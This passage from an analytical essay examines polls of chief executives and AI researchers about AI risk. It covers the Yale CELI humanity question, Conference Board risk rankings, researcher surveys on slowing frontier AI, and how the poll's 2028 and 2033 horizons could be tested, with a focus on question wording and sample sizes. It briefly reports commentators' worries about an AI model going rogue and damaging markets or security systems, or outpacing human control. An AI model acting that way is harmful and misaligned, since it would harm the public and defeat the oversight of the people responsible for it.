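The article presented these votes as a sign that CEOs wanted to rethink how AI and the internet are governed, but all three questions were about the internet, and an executive could want stricter rules for Facebook without wanting any for AI. Chief Executive did not report how many of the 200 voted, so the unanimous result could represent nearly all of them or a couple of dozen.

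AI did come up in the discussion. Roger McNamee, as sceptical as he had been a year earlier, advised the CEOs "to pause", meaning that their companies should not rush to adopt a technology that wasn't ready. Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, wanted AI tested before anyone connected it to water systems, pipelines or railways. CELI's own account, *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024), focused on business uses, such as a robot that makes tortilla chips for Chipotle and computer models that helped the grocery chain Kroger halve its checkout times.

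By June 2025, the published question was about investment in AI. More than 150 CEOs attended that month's summit, and 60% of those polled did not believe that AI hype had led to overinvestment. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) wrote in *Dizzying deal delirium* that the other 40% had significant concerns and believed "a correction to be imminent", but they gave neither the number polled nor the wording of the question. If CELI asked only whether hype had led to overinvestment, a CEO could have answered "yes" without expecting an imminent fall in the market. The description would then overstate the result, much as "seriously worried" did in CNN's story.

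In 2023, 71% of the executives said their own businesses were investing too little in AI. The 2025 result is consistent with that view, because a chief executive can think that the industry is spending too much and their own company too little.

Sonnenfeld's commentary had become somewhat darker. In 2023 he and his co-authors had complained about alarmist coverage, but two years later he and Henriques wrote that it was "not difficult to imagine" a widely available AI model going rogue and damaging financial markets or national security systems. They thought this would require a national moratorium on similar models. Such a disaster would fall well short of extinction, and they reported no vote on it. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told the summit that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) was "just not close".

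### The lettered answers of September 2025

Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* printed eight questions, with their lettered answers, from CELI's caucus in Washington on 17 September 2025. These show much more clearly how CELI writes its questions. Only one was about AI, asking whether American free-market capitalism could compete with China's "socialist market economy" in the AI race, and 73% said yes.

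Seven of the eight questions offered only "yes" and "no". The other asked when executives would see results from investments they had made in American manufacturing because of President Trump's tariffs. Its answers were a list of dates followed by an option that rejected the premise, as in the humanity question.

| Humanity question, June 2023, as reported | Investment question, September 2025, as printed |
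|---|---|
| Five years: 8% | Spring 2026: 17% |
| Ten years: 34% | November 2026: 12% |
| | November 2028: 2% |
| | Well past 2028: 10% |
| Never, and "not worried": 58% | No results expected: 59% |

One in ten respondents to the investment question chose its open-ended late answer, "well past 2028", an option the humanity question apparently lacked. But people in different situations also had to give the same answer to the investment question. In another vote at the caucus, 62% said they were not investing more in domestic manufacturing, and those who had made no such investment had little choice but to say they expected no results.

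None of the eight questions had a "don't know" option, which makes it more likely that the humanity question didn't either. One of the eight, like the humanity question, used the word "could", and 78% agreed that winning the bid for TikTok could make Larry Ellison of Oracle the world's most powerful media executive. CELI did not always word its questions neutrally. It asked whether it was right to use tariffs "to interfere in the peaceful, domestic political events of foreign countries", and 82% said no. Some of them might have answered differently without the words "interfere" and "peaceful".

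Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* reported that CELI had surveyed 70 executives and that nobody outside CELI knew who had responded. Chief Executive mistakenly wrote that "80 of those" present thought the president was wrong to press the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates. Axios gave the figure as 80%, or 56 people.

It also shows that some people skipped questions. The 2% who chose November 2028 can't be a share of all 70 voters, because one person would round to 1% and two would round to 3%. At most 66 of the 70 can have answered that question. Such checks require both the full list of answers and the number of voters.

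### The Conference Board and AI as a business risk

The Conference Board, a business research group, surveys the heads of large American companies every quarter with the Business Council, an association of chief executives. They questioned 142 CEOs between 3 and 16 February 2026. Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Rose Significantly in Q1* (2026) reported that "AI and new technology" came first among the business risks "impacting their industries". Sixty percent of the CEOs named it, up from 53% a quarter earlier, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026), and it had not come first before in the two years that the Conference Board had asked about it.

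CIO Dive reported that AI led geopolitical risk by one percentage point, or one or two people in a group of 142, and cyber-risk by four points. It also wrote that 60% of the CEOs ranked AI as the leading risk, which cannot be right because the shares for the three risks add up to 175%. The CEOs must have been able to name more than one risk. AI was the one they named most often, but some of the 60% may have considered another risk more serious.

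A risk to an industry also differs from a danger to humanity. CIO Dive explained that a company that invests too little in AI may fall behind bolder rivals, while one that invests too much may earn a poor return and anger its shareholders. Falling behind is a danger only if AI works well, and the usual remedy is to buy more of it. The CEOs seem to have reasoned this way. In the same survey, the share planning to raise capital spending over the next year rose from 22% to 35%, and the Conference Board's confidence index rose from 48 to 59, where anything above 50 is positive. CEOs who had just concluded that AI might soon kill everyone would probably have been less optimistic.

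An executive who answered "never" or "five years" in June 2023 could have named AI as a top business risk in February 2026 without changing their mind. Comparing the 60% with CELI's 42% therefore doesn't show that fear of AI had grown.

The confidence index soon fell, to 47 in a May survey of 141 CEOs, as Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2* (2026) reported. It recovered to 52 in the summer, then dropped to 46 in a survey of 131 CEOs between 21 September and 5 October. EconoTimes' *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (2026) listed cybersecurity, AI and geopolitics as the top three business risks in that survey, and CEOs rated all three higher than before. If the risks are listed in order, AI no longer ranked first.

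Peck (2026), in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, reported that 94% of CEOs in the autumn survey put cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns. Hacking can do a company enormous damage, but it is a familiar kind of harm, and few CEOs were cutting back because of it. According to EconoTimes, 89% planned to maintain or increase their capital investment. The Conference Board's chief economist told Peck that energy prices had contributed to the fall in confidence, so the fall is not a measure of anxiety about AI.

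Like CELI's guests, the Conference Board's respondents are not typical of chief executives in general. Marketplace (2025) noted that they all run Fortune 500 companies, and quoted an economist at the ratings agency Fitch who said that such CEOs are much more optimistic than the heads of smaller firms. But the Conference Board asks about the same subjects every quarter and publishes its sample size and dates, so readers can track changes in opinion among large companies. They can't do this with CELI's humanity question, because CELI has published only one result on it.

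### Researchers and AI developers

AI researchers have faced a question closer to the one CELI put to its executives. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most powerful systems. How well the result represents the whole field depends on how many researchers took part and how the organizers recruited them. It also depends on how the majority divides between the two policies, since slowing could mean a few more months of testing before each release, while stopping could mean closing the laboratories.

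An earlier survey of AI researchers found less support for restraint. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April that four in ten thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. The two surveys do not establish that opposition grew from 40% to more than half in nineteen months, because opposing development "as quickly as possible" is a milder position than wanting to slow down, and the surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers.

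Both surveys measured what researchers wanted done, whereas the humanity question was about what might happen. A researcher might favour a slowdown to protect jobs or limit disinformation, without thinking about extinction. An executive might believe that AI could destroy humanity but still oppose a slowdown for fear that China would not join in. CELI has published no vote on slowing frontier AI, so its guests' views on a slowdown cannot be compared directly with the researchers'.

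Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have been much more explicit than the other chief executives. In September 2026 they took their warnings to the United Nations, where they urged world leaders to work together on governing AI and said it could outpace humanity's ability to control it, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026). Both men run companies that build these systems, so they know far more about them than the head of a retailer or a drinks company does, and they also have a large commercial stake in how governments respond.

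Their warnings don't show what chief executives in general believe. Nor do they show that the two companies' leaders had changed their minds, since both had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction before the Yale poll. Amodei has also put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure Sonnenfeld and Henriques cited. This is more informative than saying that AI "could" destroy humanity, but it gives no time frame, and "really badly" may include outcomes that humanity would survive.

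### June 2028 and June 2033

The poll's five-year and ten-year periods end in June 2028 and June 2033. Humanity's survival past those dates would not refute the claim that AI could have destroyed it. An executive who chose "ten years" because they saw a 5% chance of disaster would still have expected humanity to be here in 2033.

Humanity's survival to June 2033 would count against some of the views behind that answer much more than others. Suppose two forecasts seem equally credible at the start, one putting the chance of disaster by then at 1% and the other at 90%. Survival has a 99% chance under the first and a 10% chance under the second, so if it happens, the first becomes about ten times as credible as the second. Survival would hardly separate the 1% forecast from a forecast of zero, under which it has a 100% chance. CELI recorded only "ten years", so nobody could tell which of the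 40 or so executives who chose it had made a bad forecast.

The dates matter even less if "could" referred to what AI would be capable of. On that reading, the danger would begin around 2028 or 2033 and would not end then. Humanity's survival alone would not settle whether the claim was right, so people would have to examine the AI systems of the time and judge whether any was capable of destroying humanity.

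The 69 executives who answered "never" made a claim about the whole future, so no deadline can confirm it. If humanity is safe in June 2033, AI might still destroy it in 2034 or 2100. Each safe year only makes their answer slightly more believable.

The answer "it could never happen" could still be proved wrong. It would be wrong if AI destroyed humanity on any date, though nobody would be left to record the result if everyone died. Taken literally, it would also be wrong if AI gained the power to destroy humanity but never used it. Strong evidence of that power would therefore refute the answer while people were still alive.
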